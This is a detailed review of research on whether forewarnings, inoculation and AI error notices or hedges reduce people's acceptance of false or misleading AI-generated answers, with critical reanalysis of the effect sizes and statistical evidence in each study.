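In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined experiments in which researchers told people that they were about to receive a message opposing their views. Wood and Quinn left out inoculation studies, so the participants got a warning but no counterarguments.

In 17 experiments that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people by 0.38 standard deviations. It made little difference whether the researchers announced the speaker's position, the speaker's intention to persuade, or both. But the message still influenced warned people. In seven comparisons, they ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a message.

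The two averages come from different experiments, and the warnings were tested under easier conditions, so the averages don't show that a warning does almost as much as a full inoculation. In Wood and Quinn's review, the message followed within 15 minutes of the warning, and only one study had usable results from two weeks later. The Dutch students, by contrast, had to resist an attack days after the inoculation.

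The effect of warnings also varied widely around the average of 0.38. In six experiments, researchers compared topics that mattered to people personally with topics that did not. For example, some students heard that their university would soon introduce a demanding final examination, while others heard that it would do so years later. Warnings increased resistance by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it did not. Two of these experiments had extreme results, so the 0.92 is uncertain, but the difference was in the same direction in five of the six.

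Warnings also stopped working when people could not think about them. In three experiments, researchers gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no significant effect. In three others, people wrote down their thoughts during the interval and resisted the message strongly (0.64 standard deviations). This fits the idea that a warning only motivates people to find arguments, so it will do little for people who are busy or don't care.

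McGuire and Papageorgis tested a warning in 1962, and Wood and Quinn calculate that it reduced persuasion by only 0.02 standard deviations. If people were unprepared to defend their belief in truisms, as McGuire thought, that could explain the small effect. But with only 24 people in each group, the true effect could have been more than half a standard deviation in either direction.

People may need time to prepare even when they have arguments. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence* (1975), Hass and Grady warned some people ten minutes before a speech and others immediately before it. A warning about the speaker's topic and position helped only when it came ten minutes before. A warning that the speaker intended to persuade them helped in both cases, perhaps because people could become wary without knowing what the speaker would argue.

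A stronger warning does not necessarily work better. Compton reports that when an inoculation includes both a forewarning and a refutation, the forewarning produces most of the feeling of threat. But the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains did not show that more threat leads to more resistance. People seem to need enough threat to start defending their position, but alarming them further may have no effect.

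### Agreeing before the message arrives

Warnings can also backfire, at least for a while. In 20 experiments, researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. On average, warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear.

This happened mainly when people thought they were likely to be persuaded. They moved by 0.71 standard deviations when they expected an expert, but did not move when they expected someone like themselves. If the researchers then cancelled the message, the change largely disappeared. Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation that people do not like to think of themselves as gullible, and that someone who already half agrees with a speaker has less reason to feel persuaded.

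Error notices probably don't make people move towards a view before they hear the argument for it. In three experiments where people learned only the topic of the message and not the speaker's position, their attitudes did not change significantly. A notice under a chatbot's text box doesn't even mention a topic. The early shift is more relevant to warnings about how persuasive AI has become. Someone who reads that a very persuasive system is about to argue for a particular view might move towards that view in advance, although the change might not last.

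A more general difficulty is that nearly all these experiments involved people who already had an opinion and expected someone to oppose it, whereas many chatbot users have no position to defend.

### Inoculation against techniques and sources

McGuire inoculated people against particular claims. This is impractical when nobody knows which false claim people will meet next, so later researchers have also tried to protect people against misleading techniques. A researcher might explain how a false choice between two extremes works and show a harmless example. Someone who learns to recognise the technique can then do so on any subject.

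Fransen and colleagues point out that teaching people about manipulation techniques changes what inoculation does. McGuire's students practised defending a belief, whereas people who learn about techniques practise recognising suspicious messages. Recognising manipulation does not necessarily prevent it from working. For example, some viewers believed that a video was a deepfake but still thought the man in it was guilty.

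A third approach is to inoculate people against a source. Spearing and colleagues tried this with AI. Their inoculation lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence.

Inoculation can also be passive or active. In the passive form, people read or watch a refutation someone else has prepared. In some early experiments on the active form, people wrote their own refutations, and Fransen and colleagues note that this worked about as well as reading one. More recently, researchers have developed games such as *Bad News*, in which players learn about manipulation by producing fake news.

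*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known trial of technique-based inoculation outside the laboratory. The researchers made short videos about five manipulation techniques, including emotional language, scapegoating and false choices. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 participants, people who watched a video became better at recognising the technique and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers also ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and tested 22,632 users. Those who had seen one were about 5% better on average at recognising a technique in a headline.

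The gain is small, but such advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people. The YouTube test is weaker evidence about what people believe or share, because recognising a technique in a test question is easier than resisting it in a post from a friend.

AI companies would have trouble adapting the method to ordinary chatbot errors. Scapegoating and emotional language are visible in a text, but when a chatbot invents a court case, the reference can look exactly like a real one, so there may be no technique to recognise. A company could still teach users which kinds of answer to check, such as those with quotations and citations, which OpenAI's help page already lists among the likely errors.

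### The dispute over discernment

Many researchers judged inoculation games by whether players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. Lower ratings could mean that players had become better at telling fake news from real news, or that they had become more doubtful of all news. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to separate the two.

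They used receiver operating characteristic curves. To draw one, a researcher takes people's ratings, tries every possible cut-off between "true" and "false", and plots the share of true items that people accept at each cut-off against the share of false items they accept. Someone who only becomes stricter moves along the same curve, while someone who gets better at telling the items apart moves to a higher one. The area under the curve therefore measures discernment separately from strictness. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who separates the items perfectly.

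Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games did not improve discernment when the true and fake items were comparable. Instead, players called more items false, both true and fake. The result was awkward for the field because the games were among its most prominent interventions and earlier studies had reported that they worked.

Supporters of the games have responded partly by changing them. In 2024 Leder and colleagues reported that players' discernment improved when the researchers added exercises with feedback. This remedy is plausible because players who practise only on manipulative examples learn that suspicion is always right, while feedback on genuine items shows them when they have been too suspicious.

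*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with more than 37,000 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment on average without making people more inclined to reject everything.

The two findings can both be true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined two games, whereas the meta-analysis included other forms of inoculation, such as videos, so its average gain does not guarantee that every game works. Still, the larger body of evidence now favours the view that a good inoculation can teach discernment.

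### Decay and boosters

Maertens and colleagues (2025) studied how long protection lasts in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They ran five experiments with 11,759 participants in total, using texts, videos and a game. The texts and videos could remain effective for a month, but the game's effect seemed to fade sooner.

The researchers thought protection might fade mainly because people lose the motivation to defend themselves or because they forget what they learned. Memory turned out to be especially important, and boosters that refreshed it helped maintain the protection. A reminder that only revived people's sense of threat would be less useful if they had forgotten how to respond.

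An error notice that is always on the screen could act as a constant booster only for users who have already learned the lesson it refreshes, and most never have. Repeating "ChatGPT can make mistakes" might help someone who once learned how chatbots invent references to remember it, but it doesn't explain this to someone who never learned it.

### AI literacy and general scepticism

Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested what happens when people learn about the dangers of AI but not how to spot AI-generated content. In November 2023 they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fabricate news. The video's example was an invented report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another group watched a video about using the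 same tools to make art, including a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third group watched nothing.

Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had really happened. Four were genuine, and four were false and made with AI. The disinformation video raised the odds of people calling an item fake by 16%. If people normally call half of the items fake, this is a rise of about four percentage points.

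The increase was about the same for true and false items, and discernment did not improve. Average d′ was 0.14 among people who watched the disinformation video and 0.12 among those who watched nothing. Both figures are close to zero, so participants could barely tell true items from false ones. The video gave people a reason to be suspicious of the news but no way to decide which items deserved suspicion. Most viewers said afterwards that they felt scared and did not know "what to believe anymore".

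The evidence that the video made people more sceptical is not very strong. Tulin and colleagues analysed 7,164 ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave up to eight, which can make an effect look more certain than it is. When they instead calculated a response bias for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.117). The art video's effect was also too close to the disinformation video's for the experiment to show which was worse.

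The experiment's null result still matters. A two-minute video about AI's ability to deceive, with a vivid example, did not measurably improve discernment, even though it was far longer than any error notice. It included no refutation or advice on spotting fakes, so Tulin and colleagues describe it as a forewarning rather than inoculation.

Other evidence on simple messages is more encouraging. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of researchers, reviewed 24 randomised trials of AI-generated misinformation with more than 33,000 participants (summarised in Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026, *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*). People consistently found misinformation less credible, by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, when they were given information in advance. This included short explanations of how AI systems generate content,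 reminders that these systems can make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy.

Brief warnings about AI may therefore work in some cases. But the range combines results for explanations, reminders and prompts, so it does not show the effect of a reminder alone. It also covers only how credible people found misinformation, and the Canadian results are a reason to seek the same figures for accurate content.

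### What a one-line notice contains

The table compares the ChatGPT notice with the parts of an inoculation that researchers have found useful or that McGuire's theory requires.

| Part of an inoculation | Does the notice contain it? |
|---|---|
| A forewarning | Yes, but about accidental errors and not about an attempt to persuade |
| Enough threat to motivate a defence | Possibly for new users; unlikely after thousands of exposures |
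| A weakened example | No; users see no sample of a typical error |
| A refutation | No; users do not learn why an error is wrong or how someone could have spotted it |
| Knowledge to argue with | No; this depends on what the user already knows |
| Time to prepare | Hardly any; the answer usually arrives within seconds |
| Practice with feedback | No; users rarely find out which answers were wrong |
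| A booster | Only for the warning, since there is no lesson to refresh |

The notice includes an instruction to check, but the students in McGuire's experiments could not look anything up. A reliable source could give chatbot users the missing refutation, but they are most likely to open one if something about the answer has already made them doubt it.

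## Experiments that test general AI error notices

Warnings sometimes help even without a refutation, so the ChatGPT notice might work despite the parts it lacks. Several research groups have tested it, or similar notices, on people reading or using AI output. Two trials with OpenAI's exact wording found no measurable effect on people's decisions or beliefs, but some similar notices made people less willing to accept false answers.

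### A second opinion for medical students

Kıyak and colleagues tested the notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that disagreed with whichever diagnosis they had picked and explained why the other one was correct. One group saw the notice displayed prominently with this feedback. All the students could then change their answers.

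Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to a rate with the notice of anywhere from about 8% to about 32%. The notice could have halved or doubled the influence of ChatGPT's advice, and the trial could easily have missed it. The trial's title says that such warnings "fail", which is stronger than the data support.

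Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the notice had no effect because the students already trusted ChatGPT about as little as they could. They cite the students' weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own answer toward an adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. It averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. But the students had only two diagnoses to choose from, so each either kept their diagnosis (0) or switched (1), and the average is the share who switched. In studies where people estimate numbers, they can move part of the way, which makes the two averages hard to compare.

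Another reason so few students switched is that each case fitted both diagnoses, so they had little reason to give up a first choice, no matter who disagreed with it. A comparison group that got the same feedback from a human doctor would have shown whether distrust of ChatGPT was responsible. The students still followed the advice about one time in six, so a warning could still have lowered that rate.

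The notice may have encouraged students to argue against the AI, as inoculation theory would predict, without changing their decisions. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

### The notice after a misleading article

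Spearing and colleagues tested the same notice in the first of their two experiments on the article about trickle-down economics. The 603 American participants were in six groups of about 100. One group read the article and then the notice, spent a minute on a word puzzle, and then answered questions about economics and about AI.

Judging from the reported statistics, the article shifted people's views by about 0.64 standard deviations when no notice followed it and by about 0.58 when one did. The notice removed about a tenth of the article's influence, a difference that was far from statistically significant. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.28 standard deviations either way, so the notice may have removed as much as half of the influence or none at all. Spearing and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data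 were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis, which researchers usually call moderate evidence of no effect.

The result for trust is less clear. The notice did not significantly change how much people said they trusted AI-generated information (p = 0.109), but the Bayes factor of 1.57 is only weak evidence for or against an effect.

It also made little difference whether people thought ChatGPT or a man called Alex Kennedy had written the article. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold, so people probably noticed it. Knowing that a text comes from AI evidently doesn't make people discount it much, at least compared with a text by a stranger.

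Spearing and colleagues report that an earlier study by Kreps and colleagues (2022) found inconsistent effects from a disclaimer saying that an article might contain misleading information and AI-generated content. Among Democrats, the disclaimer lowered the credibility of a story that suited their politics but not of one that didn't. The pattern was reversed among Republicans.

### Explaining AI's faults and correcting the article

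In the same experiment, another group first read a 174-word explanation of why AI-generated text can be biased or false. This lowered trust in AI by about 0.4 standard deviations but left the article's influence almost unchanged.

The second experiment, with 620 people, was designed to give the explanation a better chance of working. Spearing and colleagues had ChatGPT write a new article containing invented experts, statistics and conferences. They also lengthened the explanation to 301 words and added a warning that AI tools can invent evidence and attach it to real or fake experts, as this article did. Another group instead read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. A further group read both the explanation and the correction.

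| What people read with the article | Article's remaining influence (standard deviations, approximate) | Share of influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.85 | – |
| Explanation of AI's faults, before | 0.60 | 29% |
| Correction, after | 0.49 | 43% |
| Both | 0.20 | 76% |

The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008), while the reduction from the explanation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.071). The two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.41), so these results don't show that the correction worked better. Only the group that read both had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never seen the article. Some influence may have remained even in that group, since the Bayes factor for "no influence left" was only about 2.

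Reading both the explanation and the correction had a benefit close to the sum of their separate benefits, so the two may have worked independently. The data also fit the interpretation that Spearing and colleagues lean towards, in which the explanation made people suspicious, but they knew too little economics to find the flaws until the correction pointed them out.

Later research suggests that explaining AI's faults can reduce the influence of AI-generated misinformation without a correction. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others read it and also did an educational activity. Both versions lowered trust in AI and reduced, but did not eliminate, the misleading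 article's influence on people's beliefs. The version with the activity was more effective.

The two studies' results may differ because of their topics. People's views on tax cuts for the rich are tied to their politics, and they may accept an article that agrees with them whatever they think of its author. Few people hold strong views about nanoparticles. Chance could also explain the difference, because experiments with about 100 people per group will sometimes detect a modest benefit and sometimes miss it.

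### A warning when people can see the right answer

The best evidence for a general warning comes from an experiment in which people hardly needed the AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to imagine they were doctors diagnosing a made-up disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Participants first practised with feedback until they could do this reliably.

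Participants then classified 60 pictures with a simulated AI's recommendation above each one. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, always those with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. Finally, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

Before starting the second experiment, all 198 participants read that recommendations from AI systems can help to reduce human error. Half of them also read, on the same screen, that these systems are "not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The control group read only the first statement, which praised AI.

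While the AI was advising them, people who had been warned misclassified about 17% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with about 30% for people who had not been warned. After the researchers switched the AI off, both groups continued to make its characteristic mistake. The warned group made it 14% of the time, compared with 28% for the unwarned group. The difference between the groups was significant across the whole task (p = 0.005).

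The warning did not seem to make people reject good advice. The AI was right about the pictures with 40% dark cells, which should be about equally hard to judge, and both groups misclassified about 6% of them. The warning therefore seems to have improved discernment, but the gain was only a little over one error avoided in 60 decisions, because the AI was usually right.

Vicente and Matute then repeated the experiment with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising people. Unwarned people misclassified 35% of the pictures the AI got wrong, and warned people misclassified 32%. The group without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same pictures, so bad advice made people about eight times as likely to get an easy picture wrong.

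Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still helped once the AI was off, but warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly when compared directly. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been borderline. The conclusion relies instead on comparing each group with people who had never had the AI. Unwarned people made significantly more errors than this group (24% against 6%), while warned people did not (15%). One of these comparisons can reach significance and the other miss it even if warned and unwarned people don't really differ.

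The repeat experiment was small enough that it could have missed a benefit as large as the original one, so its result does not refute the first. An average of the two results, weighted toward the more precise one, suggests that the warning prevented about 9 errors for every 100 wrong recommendations, give or take 7. The benefit is probably real, but smaller than the first experiment suggested.

### Notices attached to every answer

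Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, at the beginning. Other researchers have attached a notice to each answer, which is closer to what chatbot users see.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers by ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle fabrication, and six contained an obvious one. For one question, the true answer was "white" and the subtle fabrication was "pale violet". The obviously fabricated answer was neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies. About half of the participants saw a notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The researchers modelled it on ChatGPT's 2023 notice, which Willison criticised.

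People who saw the notice rated both kinds of false answer as less accurate, but their ratings of true answers did not change significantly. The notice's effect depended significantly on how much fabrication an answer contained (p = 0.008). These ratings count against the common assumption that a vague notice can only make people more sceptical of everything. People who saw the notice also clicked "dislike" more often, but were no less likely to share an answer.

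The effect was small, however, and there are two reasons for caution. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the notice understated how unreliable this chatbot was. Nahar and colleagues also compared average ratings instead of calculating discernment directly. If people were already almost certain about the true answers, judging all the answers more strictly might lower their ratings of only the doubtful ones.

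Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured how people used a chatbot's advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. For one group of 100, each piece of advice ended with a reminder that the chatbot might not know the full context and that they should "verify this information".

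The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. They divided the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that people followed, and called the result the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that people followed helpful and unhelpful advice at the same rate.

This ratio can rise when people merely become stricter. The invented readers in the first section's table accepted 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones, a ratio of 1.33. The warning that only made them stricter would have raised the ratio to about 1.58, although they were no better at spotting errors. d′ and c are therefore worth calculating from the same results. For the jars, the table counts people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

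| | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 1.32 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 | 0.57 | −0.36 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have improved people's discernment and hardly changed their general willingness to follow advice. On the jars, discernment stayed the same and people became somewhat less willing to follow advice. A plausible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who doubts the advice can reread the question and find the flaw. Someone who doubts an estimate of the beans in a jar can't check it, because they can't count the beans hidden in the middle.

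The statistical evidence for the improvement is thin. Bo and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the ratio on the logic questions, with no correction for multiple tests. They tested three interventions on this ratio in four ways each, and only this one of the twelve results was significant. The reported p-values also appear to be one-sided, since a comparison between two identical rates of 80% has a p-value of 0.5. A two-sided test would raise the 0.04 to about 0.08. People who saw the disclaimer also did not get significantly more questions right.

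The disclaimer had one other apparent benefit, again only on the logic questions. People usually became more confident after following the AI's advice, but only the disclaimer group's confidence rose less when the advice was bad than when it was good (p = 0.04).

### A disclaimer from a classroom tutor

Most of these participants were paid and had little at stake. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a disclaimer with 199 students who did an assignment for bonus marks in a Canadian university course on databases. The students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers had instructed the tutor to end each reply with a reminder of its limitations and a request to check its accuracy.

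The tutor was bad at this question, and students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it but became more confident in their answers. Students lost 0.05 marks if they saw the disclaimers and 0.14 if they didn't (p = 0.06). Those who saw the disclaimers also changed slightly fewer of their answers, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

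Bo, Kumar and colleagues write that the disclaimers improved performance and recommend them as a cheap way to reduce overreliance. The results are encouraging but don't establish that the disclaimers helped. Students in both groups did worse after using the tutor, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the tutor mostly gave poor help, the experiment also can't show whether students would have resisted good advice just as much.

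The disclaimers did affect how students talked to the tutor. Students who saw them wrote messages averaging 26 words, compared with 22 in the other group (p = 0.03), perhaps because they explained their reasoning or challenged the tutor's answers. Similarly, the medical students seemed somewhat more likely to argue with ChatGPT after seeing the notice. A notice may lead people to engage more with an AI system even when it doesn't change their final answer.

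Some students also objected to doing the checking themselves. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility and "not on me". Several asked for citations or references to the course material to make checking easier.

### A review and a claim of overconfidence

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the interventions they considered. "Mixed" is fair, but "weakest" is harder to defend because only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning, and the reviewers left out the experiments by Vicente and Matute and by Nahar and colleagues, whose results are among the most favourable to such warnings.

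The review's argument relies mainly on the results from the medical students and from the economics article. The economics result it cites is for an explanation of AI's faults, which was much longer than a general warning. The review's table lists the outcomes as belief accuracy and sharing intentions, whereas Spearing and colleagues measured agreement with economic claims and trust in AI. The review is more persuasive when it suggests that warnings should direct people to the kinds of content most likely to be wrong, which a general notice cannot do.

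In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory study from August 2026, Todkar argues that an error notice could also backfire by making an AI system look honest. His 52 respondents read short passages about finance, medicine and AI, either with no disclaimer or with one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. They rated how much they trusted the passage and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

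The placement of the disclaimer did not significantly affect how much influence people said it had. These ratings are doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner. Those people may have been guessing what the researcher expected, or thinking of disclaimers in general.

The evidence that disclaimers increase trust comes from written comments, such as one respondent's remark that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Disclaimers could have this effect on some users, and the possibility is worth testing. But to show that disclaimers cause overconfidence, a researcher would need to compare how much people trusted the same passages with and without one, and check whether that trust was justified. In the larger experiments, no notice significantly increased people's acceptance of false answers.

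### What could explain the conflicting results

The table puts the main results on a common scale. Positive numbers mean that people who saw the notice were less influenced by the AI's wrong or disputed answers. The estimates are approximated from the published statistics, and the outcomes range from ratings to decisions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Task | When the notice appeared | Could people judge the answer themselves? | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
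|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous diagnoses | With the advice | No, both diagnoses fitted | 0.0 (−0.5 to 0.4) |
| Economics article | After the article | Rarely | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.3) |
| True and fabricated answers | With every answer | Often | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Tissue pictures, first test | Once, before the task | Yes | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.6) |
| Tissue pictures, repeat | Once, before the task | Yes | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |
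| Logic questions | With every answer | Yes, with effort | 0.3 (−0.1 to 0.6) |
| Jars of beans | With every answer | Only roughly | 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) |
| Database question | With every reply | Partly | 0.3 (0.0 to 0.6) |

(For the true and fabricated answers, the figure is the drop in ratings of all the answers together.)

The simplest explanation is that most of the experiments were too small. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations lies within every interval in the table. To detect it four times out of five, researchers need about 390 people in each group, and none of these experiments had much more than 200. With 100 people in each group, they would detect it only about three times in ten. So even if every notice had worked equally well, some experiments would have found a benefit and others none.

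In the tissue task, an effect of 0.2 would prevent about 7 errors for every 100 wrong recommendations. A notice takes almost no effort to display, so this would be worthwhile if the notice did not also lead people to reject more correct answers. The experiments with tissue pictures and fabricated answers suggest that this side effect can be avoided.

The results also fit the idea that a notice helps when people can judge the answer for themselves. Most of the larger benefits came from tasks where people could see the error or work it out. People who read the economics article mostly lacked the knowledge to do either, and the medical students' cases had no right answer. Theories of warnings predict the same pattern, because nearly all assume that people have another answer to use instead. The comparison between logic questions and jars is especially useful because the same people did both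 tasks with the same disclaimer.

However, the repeated tissue experiment shows that a warning can fail even when people are able to see the right answer. The task was as easy as before, but the warning had little effect while the AI was advising people. Vicente and Matute also describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI system's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its incorrect advice.

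Placement is a weaker explanation. Only the people who read the economics article saw the notice after they had finished reading, and it had little effect on them. Late warnings also failed in the Kraków experiments on reasoning, although early ones worked. But the people who read about economics also lacked the knowledge to spot the errors, so we cannot separate the effect of placement from the effect of knowledge. Todkar varied the placement within one study but asked people only for their impressions. A better experiment would show the same notice before or after the same answers and count how many wrong answers people accept.

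Initial trust in AI could explain why the notice did not affect the medical students, who followed ChatGPT's advice only about 15% of the time, but it explains little else. The database students also distrusted AI initially, rating their trust in chatbots at 3.15 out of 7, yet they showed one of the larger apparent benefits from the notice. In the two tissue experiments, unwarned people followed bad advice about equally often (30% and 35% of the time), but the warning worked much better in the first experiment.

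In the tissue experiments, the unwarned group read only that AI can help to reduce human error. This praise could have made them unusually trusting and so made the warning look more effective, but an earlier experiment in the same series suggests it didn't. Its control group read a neutral description of the AI and misclassified 29% of the pictures the AI got wrong, about the same share as the people who read the praise. The participants and pictures differed somewhat between the experiments, so this is only a rough check.

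Showing people praise followed by a warning may be a realistic test. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the companies that post disclaimers also advertise their systems, and that the advertising may suppress the scepticism the disclaimers are meant to create. A ChatGPT user has probably heard far more about what the system can do than about its mistakes.

None of these researchers reported whether a notice led anyone to check an answer against another source. Bo and colleagues told participants to verify the advice but also asked them not to use outside help. The students with the database tutor could have opened their lecture slides, but the researchers recorded only their answers, their opinions and their conversations with the tutor. A notice that doesn't change people's first reaction could still be useful if it led a few more of them to check a reliable source before acting. To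 find out, researchers would need to let participants look things up and collect the records of checking that Blanchard and colleagues call for.

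## Experiments on more informative AI disclosures

The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is the same for every answer, so users can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. Researchers have tested more informative disclosures, such as hedges in particular answers, links to sources and descriptions of a system's weaknesses. Some of these helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones. But many people still did not check anything, and those who did often missed the error.

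### Uncertainty stated in the answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of its eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web.

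People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this significantly, to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant change. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, but only because the AI was wrong so often. With unhedged AI answers, people were right 88.5% of the time when the AI was right and 33.0% when it was wrong. On the same questions, people without AI were right 77.9% and 64.7% of the time. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, people would do better with it than without it once it was right more than about three quarters of the time.

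Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. The table compares hedged and unhedged answers, with d′ calculated from the reported estimates.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
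| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less likely to accept the hedged answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as expected when hedges are placed at random. The impersonal hedge led people to reject about 12 more of every 100 right answers and about 15 more of every 100 wrong ones. On a system that is right nine times out of ten, it would do more harm than good unless accepting a wrong answer were much more harmful than rejecting a right one.

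People who saw first-person hedges also rejected more of the unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. Perhaps an occasional "I'm not sure" reminded them to be careful in general. But this analysis was exploratory, and the groups may have differed by chance. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed displays on similar medical questions with 192 people in four groups of 48. One group saw a bar showing how uncertain the AI was about its whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw red shading on the words the model had been less sure of. None of these displays made people more accurate. The groups that saw them got between 61.7% and 64.8% of the questions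 right, compared with 65.7% for the group that saw no uncertainty information.

The shaded words made people agree with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%, and agreement rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One of them said the tool had already summarised all the key information. A detailed display of uncertainty can evidently replace the checking that its designers meant to encourage.

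The uncertainty figures in this experiment came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers wanted to show people what such models typically produce, so they did not select for good figures. Better figures might have helped more. Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts of a chatbot's advice and also found no significant improvement in appropriate reliance.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

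Hedges can improve discernment only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The probability a language model assigns to its answer contains some information about whether that answer is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They showed people three models' answers, with the usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

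The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing, while people's estimates scored about 0.6. The explanations sounded much the same whether the model was confident or not.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

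The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it did. In those ratings, people judged the AI's answers more accurately and with better discernment. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation. Nobody in the experiment used a system whose hedges were consistently informative, and people who did might learn to trust the hedges more or stop reading them.

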